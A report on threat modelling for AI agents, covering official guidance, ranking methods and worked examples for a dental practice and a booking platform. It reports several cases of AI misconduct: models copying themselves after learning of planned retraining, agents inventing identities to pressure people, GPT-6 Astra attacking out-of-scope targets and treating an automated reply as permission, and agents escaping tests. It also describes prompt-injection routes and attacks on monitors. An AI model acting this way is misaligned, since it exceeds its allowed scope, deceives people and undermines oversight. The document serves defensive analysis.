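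The quality of the evidence is another reason to rank other threats higher. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", and advises regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from better-evidenced risks. The rating reflects a conflict between two studies, not an estimate of low probability. One study found that a model could copy itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the target, while the RepliBench paper found that models fell short on the component tasks. These results may be compatible, since a model can be good at copying itself and poor at getting access. The review also included only studies found by August 2025, so it leaves out the later tests of the whole chain.

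### What should raise or lower the rank

The evidence is easier to use if the analyst splits the threat by its source. If a criminal releases a self-replicating agent on purpose, only the agent's abilities matter, because the criminal supplies the intention. An agent that replicates on its own initiative must also be inclined to try, which adds another stage to the chain.

Air and colleagues' results justify ranking deliberate release higher than it deserved in 2025. The case for raising the rank of replication that a model starts on its own is weaker. Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke such attempts. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents about its planned retraining, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. However, the UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts, which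 suggests that such behaviour was rare without a specific trigger, at least in the models it had tested by late 2025.

Several findings should raise the rank of both versions:

- an agent completes the whole chain against ordinary, monitored systems that it found for itself
- copies survive a serious attempt to remove them
- each copy produces more than one other in a realistic test
- a model that runs on cheap devices completes the chain without removed security steps or helper tools

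If an agent tries to replicate during ordinary work, without instruction or provocation, the rogue version of this threat should rank higher, even if the attempt fails.

Autonomous replication should rank lower if realistic tests show that defenders reliably detect and remove copies before they can reproduce, or that cloud providers' identity and payment checks stop capable agents. One model's failure in one test should lower the rank very little, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did so in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

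A higher average on component tasks should change the threat's rank only if the improvement comes at a weak stage. Raising a stage's success rate from 60% to 90% multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by 1.5, while raising it from 5% to 50% multiplies that chance by ten. The threat model should therefore record each stage's success rate and the test conditions, so that the analyst can tell whether a new result reflects improvement at a weak stage.

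## Government documents: how definitions set the scope

A definition can remove a threat from a threat model altogether, rather than just change its ranking as new evidence can. Organisations with AI agents are likely to look for definitions in official documents. The cyber agencies of five countries have written guidance for organisations that deploy agents, three US bodies have written key practices for companies that train and test them, and the EU has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general models. An organisation that copies its scope from one of these documents also adopts the exclusions, one of which is in a footnote.

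### Guidance for organisations that use agents

In spring 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued joint guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and the NSA also recommends it to the defence sector. The agencies count attacks on an agent, weaknesses inside it and harm from its own behaviour as risks, so the scope includes all three origins of harm that CAISI distinguished.

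They sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way a team sets the system up. A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps trusting an outside scheduling component after an attacker has compromised it. The attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
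- Behaviour risks include unwanted shortcuts. An agent that has to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents. A small planning flaw makes several agents hand tasks back and forth until they strain the system. They accept one another's invented results, and one of them picks a harmful tool that feeds instructions to the rest.
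- Accountability risks make it hard to trace a mistake. Several agents approve a payment together, the payment turns out to be wrong, and the scattered logs do not reveal which agent or design choice was responsible.

The groups overlap. In the agencies' main scenario for behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. It did what the insider asked, so the case would fit just as well under privileges. Three of the five main scenarios also begin with a malicious person, although the guidance discusses agents that go wrong without one. An analyst will probably get more from using the groups as five prompts for each part of a data flow diagram than from assigning each risk to a single group. At the dental practice, the accountability prompt would lead the analyst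 to ask whether anybody could tell which agent or employee had deleted a missing appointment.

The agencies recommend threat modelling before deployment, using up-to-date catalogues from OWASP and MITRE. They acknowledge that existing catalogues concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, so they also suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works as designed. An analyst might never have found the shared package service at OpenAI from a catalogue of attack techniques, but would have had a better chance by examining which parts could influence one another.

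They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether they could drop the task. Organisations that go ahead should start small and extend the agent's access in phases. Until standards mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

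Taken literally, this advice would stop the dental practice from letting an agent read patients' emails, which contain a lot of health information. But the agencies also want high-stakes actions to require agreement from several agents and approval from a person. An agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take such actions, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they advise. An organisation also has to do some threat modelling before it can tell which tasks are low-risk. For example, the dental practice might consider moving appointments harmless because it doesn't know that the calendar password also opens the treatment records.

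### Key practices for training and testing

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test agents. It groups them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that, over the preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites.

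The US agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires this wording in official communications. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is. The agencies define an SI agent in nearly the same words that CAISI used for AI agents in January, and the dental practice's appointment agent would meet their definition.

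The intended audience is much narrower: mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

The practices are built around the "control incident", which occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the task or to keep people in control. An incident can meet this definition even if it harms nobody outside the organisation.

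The word "implicit" extends the definition to unwritten limits. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online, but one of them still crossed a limit that any operator would take for granted when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* uses this case as an example of a security incident without an intruder. It is less clear how serious an action must be to count as "significant", because the agencies leave severity scores to future work.

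The word "uninstructed" excludes the most. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any hostile source directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies explain that actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This leaves only one of CAISI's three origins of harm, the agent's own conduct. If hidden text in an email makes the dental practice's agent send out the patient list, that is not a control incident, because somebody told the agent to do it. If the agent sends the same list to an insurer on its own initiative, to speed up a claim, it probably is one.

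The agencies draw the line there because a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, an information system, while a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system. One event can be both. If a test agent breaks into a company without being told to, the tester has a control incident and the company has a cybersecurity incident.

The cause also affects the response. After a prompt injection, responders can block the sender and search for the same hidden text elsewhere, but after an uninstructed action they have to suspect other copies of the model. According to the National Law Review, the practices therefore include pausing similar agents and investigating whether they were involved or had parallel failures.

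At first, though, responders may not know which kind of event they have, because they can see only that a valid account has sent out the patient list. Some events are also a mix of both kinds. Hidden text might tell the agent to send the list, and the agent might find the file locked and guess the password. The attacker never mentioned a password, so the guess arguably was not instructed. An organisation that adopts the definition should therefore contain both kinds of event in the same way and classify them later.

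The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a tester might find an open internet connection before any agent has used it. A near-miss is a good reason to revise a threat model because it exposes a wrong assumption before anybody is hurt.

### Expecting the agent to find the gap

One of the preparation measures the agencies advise is to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Under that assumption, a risk assessment can't give an obscure misconfiguration a low likelihood just because few people would find it, as an ordinary assessment might.

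Suppose that one test environment in 20 has a wrong setting that opens it to the internet. If an agent noticed such a setting only once in 100 runs, the chance of an escape in any one run would be:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

If the analyst assumes that the agent will always find the setting, the chance is 5%, a hundred times higher. A second barrier that also fails in one in 20 environments, independently of the first, would lower it to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. These invented figures illustrate why a second barrier, which Anthropic's cyber tests largely lacked, is so valuable under this assumption.

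The same caution applies to monitoring. The National Law Review reports that testers should treat a model's outputs as possibly containing attacks on the monitors that read them. A monitor therefore belongs in the data flow diagram, with a trust boundary between it and the agent. Johnson adds that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this, because their tests produce more data than people can read.

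The agencies want a structured risk assessment before a run starts, and senior leaders should let the run begin only if they are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. After an incident, the team should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make that behaviour harder to detect. OpenAI would have needed this precaution because its training had reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels.

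None of these practices is compulsory, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, the footnote on prompt injection could determine who pays for a leak. The National Law Review also calls the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents, although the joint guidance was published months earlier.

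### Third parties and the Medicare portal

An outsider whose system a test agent enters has not agreed to the test and usually does not know about it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the key practices address the organisations that run the tests and neglect those that the tests harm. Parnes cites an incident involving the Medicare portal, in which Australia received notice only after 84 days. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and such companies benefit when potential victims worry about their defences, but the long delay is a problem regardless of that interest.

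If a portal's operators have not noticed an intrusion, they cannot replace stolen passwords, search for anything an agent left behind or warn users. By the time they hear of it, they may have deleted the logs they need. A US Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not cover every tester, but 84 days is 28 times as long as its limit.

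A delay like this can include both the time the tester takes to notice the incident and the time taken to tell the victim afterwards. Better monitoring shortens only the first, so a tester's threat model should also name the person who contacts outsiders and set a deadline for that contact. The deadline should run from when somebody has good reason to suspect an intrusion, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

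The key practices do offer outsiders some protection. NIST, NSA and CISA want testers to open a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents. According to the National Law Review's summary of the later practices, testers should also notify anyone whose system an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used that system to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victim's responders. That wording may not cover outsiders whose systems an agent probed but did not get into. Because the practices are voluntary, victims cannot insist that testers follow them.

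In the agencies' defence, a document about testing needs a narrow scope. Only the tester can restrict the agent's network, stop the run or preserve the transcript, and the operators of a health portal could not use advice about training recovery. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to cover other cases in an update of its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. Under the road map, uninstructed actions in training and evaluation belong in a separate document.

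This is a good reason to address the practices to testers, but it does not justify a tester leaving outsiders out of its own threat model. The agencies count the impact on external systems towards an incident's severity, so a tester that follows them should list other people's systems and data among its assets. Parnes's complaint is stronger as a request for a companion document written for victims. NIST's road map may eventually lead to one, but it does not help the operators of a portal today.

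Eurasia Review proposes a common format for reporting incidents and near misses, so that developers, testers, cloud providers and users in different countries can compare them. Each report would cover the task, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The report would also be useful to a victim who received it.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter addresses developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act defines this as risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could have a significant, large-scale effect on the EU's market, public or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter would therefore not cover the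 dental practice, but it might cover the developer of the model that the practice's agent uses.

Companies that sign the chapter undertake to identify the systemic risks of each model. They must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the Code, developers write a suitable number of risk scenarios, in suitable detail, for every systemic risk they identify. They then carry out risk modelling, which means working out the pathways by which the model could cause the harm. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods but does not prescribe a particular one, so a developer could use attack trees or something like Anthropic's eight pathways. This process is a form of threat modelling in which the Code partly fixes the critical objectives in advance.

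The Code also requires signatories to reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months. They must update the report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what it can do, or because a serious incident or near miss has occurred. For their most capable models on the market, they must generally send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months.

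Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must do so by other adequate means. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still assess systemic risks, but it need not follow the Code's steps. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2026.

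The Code protects the public more directly than the other two documents, but mainly against large-scale harm. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports go to authorities, so the operators of a portal that an agent had entered would still depend on someone to tell them.

### Three events under three documents

Each document's scope depends on who is responsible for the agent, who or what prompted the action, and how large the harm is. The table applies these conditions to three invented events.

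| Event | Joint guidance | Key practices | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes a dental practice's agent send out the patient list | Inside, as a prompt injection made worse by broad privileges | Outside, because an attacker instructed the agent | Outside, because one practice's leak is not a systemic risk |
| An agent in a developer's cyber test breaks into an outside company without instructions | Partly inside, because it covers such behaviour but concentrates on agents in an organisation's own systems | Inside, as a control incident | Inside as evidence about loss of control, if the Code covers the model; the duty to report depends on the harm |
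| A criminal group uses a powerful model to attack many hospitals | Mostly outside, because the hospitals do not run the agent | Outside, because the agent's operator ordered the attack | Inside, as a large-scale cyberattack |

Changing a single fact about an event can change which documents apply to it. If the criminals attack the hospitals by manipulating the hospitals' own agents, the joint guidance fully covers the attack. If the investigation at the dental practice finds no hidden text and the agent sent the list on its own initiative, the leak meets the definition of a control incident, although the practice is at the edge of the intended audience. If the same prompt injection works against one model in thousands of organisations at once, the developer may have to treat it as a systemic risk.

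The patient list is equally exposed whether or not an attacker instructed the agent. The dental practice should therefore start its threat model with the list as an asset and include every threat source that could plausibly expose it. It can then take ideas for safeguards from the joint guidance and use the October practices for shutting an agent down and preserving evidence. It can use those practices after a prompt injection too, although the US agencies' definition excludes prompt injection.

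## How to run and revise a threat model for an agent

No official document defines a scope that fits every organisation, so each organisation has to make its own threat model and keep it current. The nine steps below combine the methods from the earlier cases. A large company might give each step to a different team, while at the dental practice the owner and whoever set up the agent would do most of the work.

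### The nine steps

1. Name the decision that the model serves. At the dental practice, it might be whether the agent may send replies without anybody's approval. The person who will decide writes this down in a sentence, with a date and any hard limits, such as no tolerance for leaked treatment records. The step is finished when that person can say which finding would change the decision. If none would, there is no point in going on.

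2. Describe the environment and check the description. Whoever runs the agent draws the data flow diagram and lists what the agent can reach, and a second person checks it. The product is a diagram with a date and a method of checking beside each entry. The checker can stop at any barrier that held when somebody tried to get past it, and should mark whatever nobody could check as unknown.

3. List the critical objectives. The owner does this with someone who can speak for outsiders, such as the receptionist who deals with patients. They test each candidate for severity, reversibility, reachability and whether graver harms pass through it. They produce a short list of outcomes and a second list of what they left out and why. They can stop when new suggestions only repeat outcomes already on one of the lists.

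4. Trace the routes. A developer or security specialist builds an attack tree under each outcome, with a branch for the agent's own mistakes. A branch is detailed enough once somebody could test it or put a safeguard on it.

5. Rank the scenarios. The specialist rates the likelihoods and the owner rates the impacts, and MATRA's scoring rule turns these into an ordered list with a reason beside each rating. They can stop discussing a rating if moving it by one grade would leave the top of the list unchanged. If it would change the top, the rating needs a test.

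6. Choose safeguards. The developer proposes them, and the owner either pays for them or accepts the remaining risk in writing. The product is a list with a cost, a deadline and a name for each item. The step ends when every scenario above the owner's limit has a safeguard or a signed acceptance.

7. Test the safeguards. Somebody who did not build them tries the highest-ranked routes on a copy of the system with invented data, and records every attempt, including those that failed. Testing can stop when further attempts no longer change the rating.

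8. Record the assumptions. The specialist writes each one as a claim that could prove false, such as "the calendar password opens nothing else", and names the person who would notice. The list is complete when every Low rating has its assumptions beside it.

9. Revise. A named person watches for revision triggers and reopens the earliest step that a change affects. The product is a new dated version that lists the scores that moved. The revision is finished when somebody has followed the change through to every score that depends on it, and the rest of the model can stay as it was.

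The second step is difficult even for specialists. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test how well AI models can hack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Internet access was off, so the error distorted a test result but harmed nobody. The checker should also ask what the agent can learn. In April 2026, AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. AISI has since used AI models to search the same platform for misconfigurations, and a smaller organisation could do the same cheaply.

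For the sixth step, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide based on OWASP's work, recommends at least one safeguard that prevents and one that detects for every serious threat. It treats any threat with only a single safeguard as a gap. To decide what to build first, it divides the size of the problem by the cost of the repair:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost

Suppose neither of two safeguards exists yet, so both have a gap of 1. The first addresses a threat with severity 3 and likelihood 3 at a cost of 3, which gives a priority of 3. The second addresses a threat with severity 3 and likelihood 2 at a cost of 1, which gives a priority of 6. The developer would build the second one first, although its threat ranks lower. This order is sensible for a queue of repairs, but the developer should not use a cheap repair as an excuse to leave the worst scenario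 open for months.

AISI reports that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, so a test should give the agent at least as much time as the real job does. Buyers often cannot see an agent's code. In that case, the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* advises treating the agent's safeguards as planned, not implemented, unless the supplier or an outside auditor provides evidence that they exist.

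### Catalogues as a check for gaps

A catalogue lists threats that others have found. It is most useful after the fourth step, once the analyst has traced routes through the actual system. An analyst who consults it earlier may copy the list and never look for routes specific to the organisation.

Huang (2025) published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. Huang argued that STRIDE, PASTA and other older methods don't adequately cover unpredictable agents, attacks on machine learning and interactions between agents. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers and lists about 50 threats across them, including 13 in the top layer.

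OWASP has a ranked list of ten common weaknesses in applications built on language models and a separate list of fifteen threats to agents, numbered T1 to T15. The agent list includes threats to identity and to communication between agents. MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as getting data out of the system. An analyst can look up a part of the system in MAESTRO, a kind of weakness in OWASP's lists and an attacker's next move in ATLAS.

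The table applies MAESTRO to the dental practice's appointment agent, which reads patients' emails, searches the calendar, saves notes and sends replies. The details are invented.

| Layer | What the practice has there | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A model bought from a supplier | The model could contain a backdoor that the practice cannot see. Theft of the model is the supplier's concern. |
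| 2. Data operations | The calendar and the agent's notes | A hostile email could plant a false note. The attack trees already include this. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and the mail and calendar tools | A tool update could bring in malicious code. The trees include this too. |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | A rented server | An intruder on the server could take the calendar password. The trees include this. |
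| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs of emails and actions | New: the logs contain what patients wrote about their health, and the company that stores them can read it. |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and privacy duties | Huang's threats here mostly concern AI agents that work as security tools. The practice has none. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Patients, their own AI assistants and the reminder company | New: somebody could write in a patient's name and cancel the appointment. Threats to agent marketplaces and pricing do not apply. |

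The check adds two entries. The logs are easy to overlook as an asset because the practice keeps them for safety. Huang then looks for threats that cross layers. Here, the person impersonating a patient (layer 7) might get a new email address saved in the agent's notes (layer 2), and the mail tool (layer 3) would later send that patient's messages to the new address.

The analyst should not spend long deciding which MAESTRO layer something belongs to, because even the framework's promoters are inconsistent about this. Huang describes layer 4 as the infrastructure on which agents run, but *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) puts the agent's tools in layer 4 in one place and in layer 3 in another.

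A more serious criticism is that catalogues list classes of threat without showing which of them matter in a particular deployment. Van hamme and colleagues developed MATRA because they thought practitioners lacked a systematic way to work this out. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) object that ATLAS does not specify model versions or attack procedures, and that OWASP's list for language models does not adequately cover how risks compound when an agent reasons, remembers and uses tools. They call MAESTRO and OWASP's agent list promising but say both often put high-level models ahead of operational practice. Both groups were presenting their own alternatives, but the table supports their criticism. MAESTRO could supply the phrase "data leakage through observability", but only somebody who knew the practice could say that its logs held health information and who could read them.

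The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* partly addresses the criticism by having the analyst mark each category of threat actor as relevant, partly relevant or not relevant and justify the choice. Its five categories are outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated threats. None covers an uncompromised agent that makes a mistake, such as the one that cancelled paid bookings. The guide's layer checklist does include hallucinations and runaway agents, so an analyst who works through the layers might still catch such a mistake.

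### When to reopen the model

The step at which the team restarts depends on the trigger:

| Revision trigger | Example | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The agent can now send text messages | Step 2, because the diagram has changed |
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Step 3, to see whether more outcomes are now reachable, then steps 5 and 7 |
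| Changed supplier | Another company takes over the reminder service | Step 2, with new questions about access and security |
| Failed test | A hidden instruction gets past a filter | Step 5, for every score that relied on the filter |
| Incident elsewhere | Another organisation's agent attacks an outsider | Step 3, then a search for the same route in step 4 |
| Elapsed time | Nobody has reviewed the model for three months | Step 8, to check whether the assumptions are still true |

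The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has similar rules. The analyst returns to the architecture when components are added, but only needs to recheck a safeguard's code when that code changes. Near misses count as triggers for revision, and the whole threat model needs a review at least every quarter. The guide mentions changes in the "threat landscape" but does not name replacing the agent's AI model as a trigger. A team could easily miss such a replacement because it doesn't change the diagram.

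An incident at another organisation can justify revising a threat model before anyone fully understands what happened. When AISI disclosed in August that agents in its tests had acted against real people, its evidence on some points was still mixed, but it argued that the behaviour deserved attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". Other organisations could have asked whether their own agents had open internet access, without waiting to learn why the models had misbehaved.

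The guide schedules reviews by the size of the remaining risk, from monthly for critical risks to yearly for low ones. This schedule is weak when a low score depends on an assumption that quickly becomes outdated. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated. Under the guide's schedule, a low risk assessed in December 2025 would only just have been due for its first review.

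The NCSC's advice goes somewhat further than the test itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that favoured the models: their safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one of Windows' protections was disabled. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is reason enough to review an old likelihood rating, though not to raise every one to High.

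### What a new model can change

AISI's simulated tests of September 2026 are the clearest evidence for treating a new model as a trigger. AISI gave three OpenAI models a security test and recorded whether they carried out a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code goes into software that other people will install, on targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

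| Model | Runs with a complete attack on an out-of-scope target |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then reworded the task to expressly restrict the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

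If the runs were independent, ten runs with Sol would have about a 48% chance of including at least one such attack (1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), and ten runs with Astra would have about a 97% chance. A team that saw no such attacks in a few runs with Sol and then switched to Astra would have little reason to keep its old rating.

The figures do not apply directly to everyday use because the attacks took place only in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since Astra might have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but the test does not show how often it would do so.

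OpenAI's own results for Astra were more favourable. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection and less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI sells the model and chose the tests, but its results and AISI's can both be true, because OpenAI's tests covered ordinary work, while AISI's was a hacking exercise that gave the model a reason to leave the permitted area.

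A new model can therefore lower one rating and raise another. On the booking platform, switching from Sol to Astra might justify a lower rating for the likelihood that someone takes control of the agent through a support email. If the developer also used the agent for security testing, the rating for the likelihood that it attacks an outsider should go up. Calling the new model "safer" or "more dangerous" overall would hide one of these changes.

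AISI's test also revealed a weakness in approval steps. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.5 and Sol never asked, so a team that had tested its approval step only with those models might have missed the problem. If no person answers an approval request, the system should block the action.

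### A second pass on the booking assistant

This example starts from MATRA's safeguarded scores for the booking platform, where the customer-data leak and the corrupted bookings both scored 3. The changes that follow are invented for illustration.

The developer is tired of cancelling bookings by hand and replaces the agent's read-only database login with one that can write to bookings and invoices. The developer also gives the agent a text-messaging tool to tell customers about changes. The tool accepts any phone number and any wording.

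For the leak, the likelihood that the agent obeys a customer's email is still High. The likelihood of data getting out had been Low because the developer had restricted email recipients and filtered links in Telegram, but neither safeguard covers text messages. Sending a text takes little skill and nothing blocks it, so the new route is rated High. Each sub-goal takes the rating of its most likely route, so both are now High. With High impact, the score rises from 3 to 9.

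For the corrupted bookings, the likelihood that the model makes an error is still Moderate. The likelihood that a faulty command changes data rises from Low to High, because the database now accepts it. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, so it rises from Low to Moderate. With High impact, the score rises from 3 to 6.

The first pass covered only accidental corruption of bookings. Now that the agent has write access, a malicious customer could also corrupt them deliberately by hiding an instruction in a support email to mark an unpaid invoice as paid. This scenario scores 9 because the customer has a motive and an easy route.

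Before the changes, the developer could have left both scenarios alone and worked on anything with a higher score. Now they come first. The two scores of 9 are tied, but the developer can restore altered records from a backup and cannot take back leaked ones, so the leak goes to the top. The new order of work is:

1. Switch off the text tool until the next item is ready.
2. Replace free wording with fixed messages. The agent chooses a message, and the booking program fills in the time and takes the phone number from the booking.
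3. Replace the write access with a function that changes one booking at a time, only for the customer who wrote in, and cannot touch invoices. Anything larger waits for the developer's approval.
4. Try to get past both safeguards, and restore a backup once to make sure that it works.

If the tests succeed and bypassing either safeguard takes at least moderate skill, all three scores return to 3. The agent can still cancel the wrong booking by mistake, but one wrong cancellation has Low impact and scores 2.

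The condition about skill is an assumption for the eighth step, because the first pass rated the malicious customer's capability as Low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. AISI did not measure how much such a model would help a human attacker, and the public version has safeguards. But suppose that AI tools raise the customer's capability to Moderate. Under MATRA's matrices, no safeguard could then bring a route that demands moderate skill below Moderate:

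| Scenario | First pass, with safeguards | After the two changes | With new safeguards | Same safeguards, more capable customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A customer has records altered | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| The agent corrupts records by mistake | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The last column involves no change to the platform. If getting round a safeguard takes high skill, its score stays at 3 even against the more capable customer, so developers have a reason to choose stronger safeguards than they need against today's attackers.

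The second pass is also incomplete. Text messages reach customers in the developer's name, so the scenarios about unauthorised messages and tricking customers into giving up their data need new scores too. The developer can find these scenarios by searching the attack trees for every sub-goal that involves sending something.

### Automatic reruns

Developers change agents often, and few will repeat nine steps after each change. Leath and Huang describe a tool, TITO, that reads an agent's source code and produces a threat model based on MAESTRO. TITO scanned their example agent, which had five tools, in about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It traced how a user's message could influence the model, which could then run commands on the computer with no check in between.

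TITO can run on each proposed code change and block the change if it finds a critical threat. It can also compare the threat models from before and after the change and report only new threats. This is necessary because Leath and Huang found critical threats in every tool-using agent they scanned, so a full report would repeat the same warnings each time and developers would stop reading it. Leath and Huang say that teams then add checks earlier in their work, but they are describing their own tool and give no figures.

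However, comparing versions won't reveal a route that the first scan missed, because the route never appears as a change. A person therefore still has to check the first version against the real environment.

According to Leath and Huang, TITO is also limited to MAESTRO's first three layers and would need data from the running system to cover the other four. On the booking platform, it should detect the text tool, because the developer has to add that in the code. It would probably miss the write access if the developer granted it on the database's administration page. Nothing would trigger a run if a supplier replaced a model under the same name, another agent started using the same folder or an outside company had an incident.

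### Attack graphs from system data

ATAG, by Gandhi and colleagues, generates the attack routes. It extends MulVAL, an existing open-source program that builds attack graphs, which resemble attack trees but let several routes share the same steps. The program takes facts and rules as input. A fact might be that one agent passes its output to another, or that an agent lacks an input filter. A rule defines what follows from a combination of facts. Under one of ATAG's rules, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes input from users, runs on a model with a certain known weakness and has no input filter. The program applies the rules until nothing new follows and produces a graph of every route it can derive.

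Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications. The first plans trips with three agents, which choose the destination, research it and write the itinerary. ATAG derived an attack route in which a manipulated request to the first agent causes the second to visit a hostile website and the third to recommend a dangerous place. The second application answers email, and there ATAG derived a route in which a stranger's message causes the last agent to send out private mail. These routes are tedious to find by hand, and an analyst who examined each agent separately could miss them.

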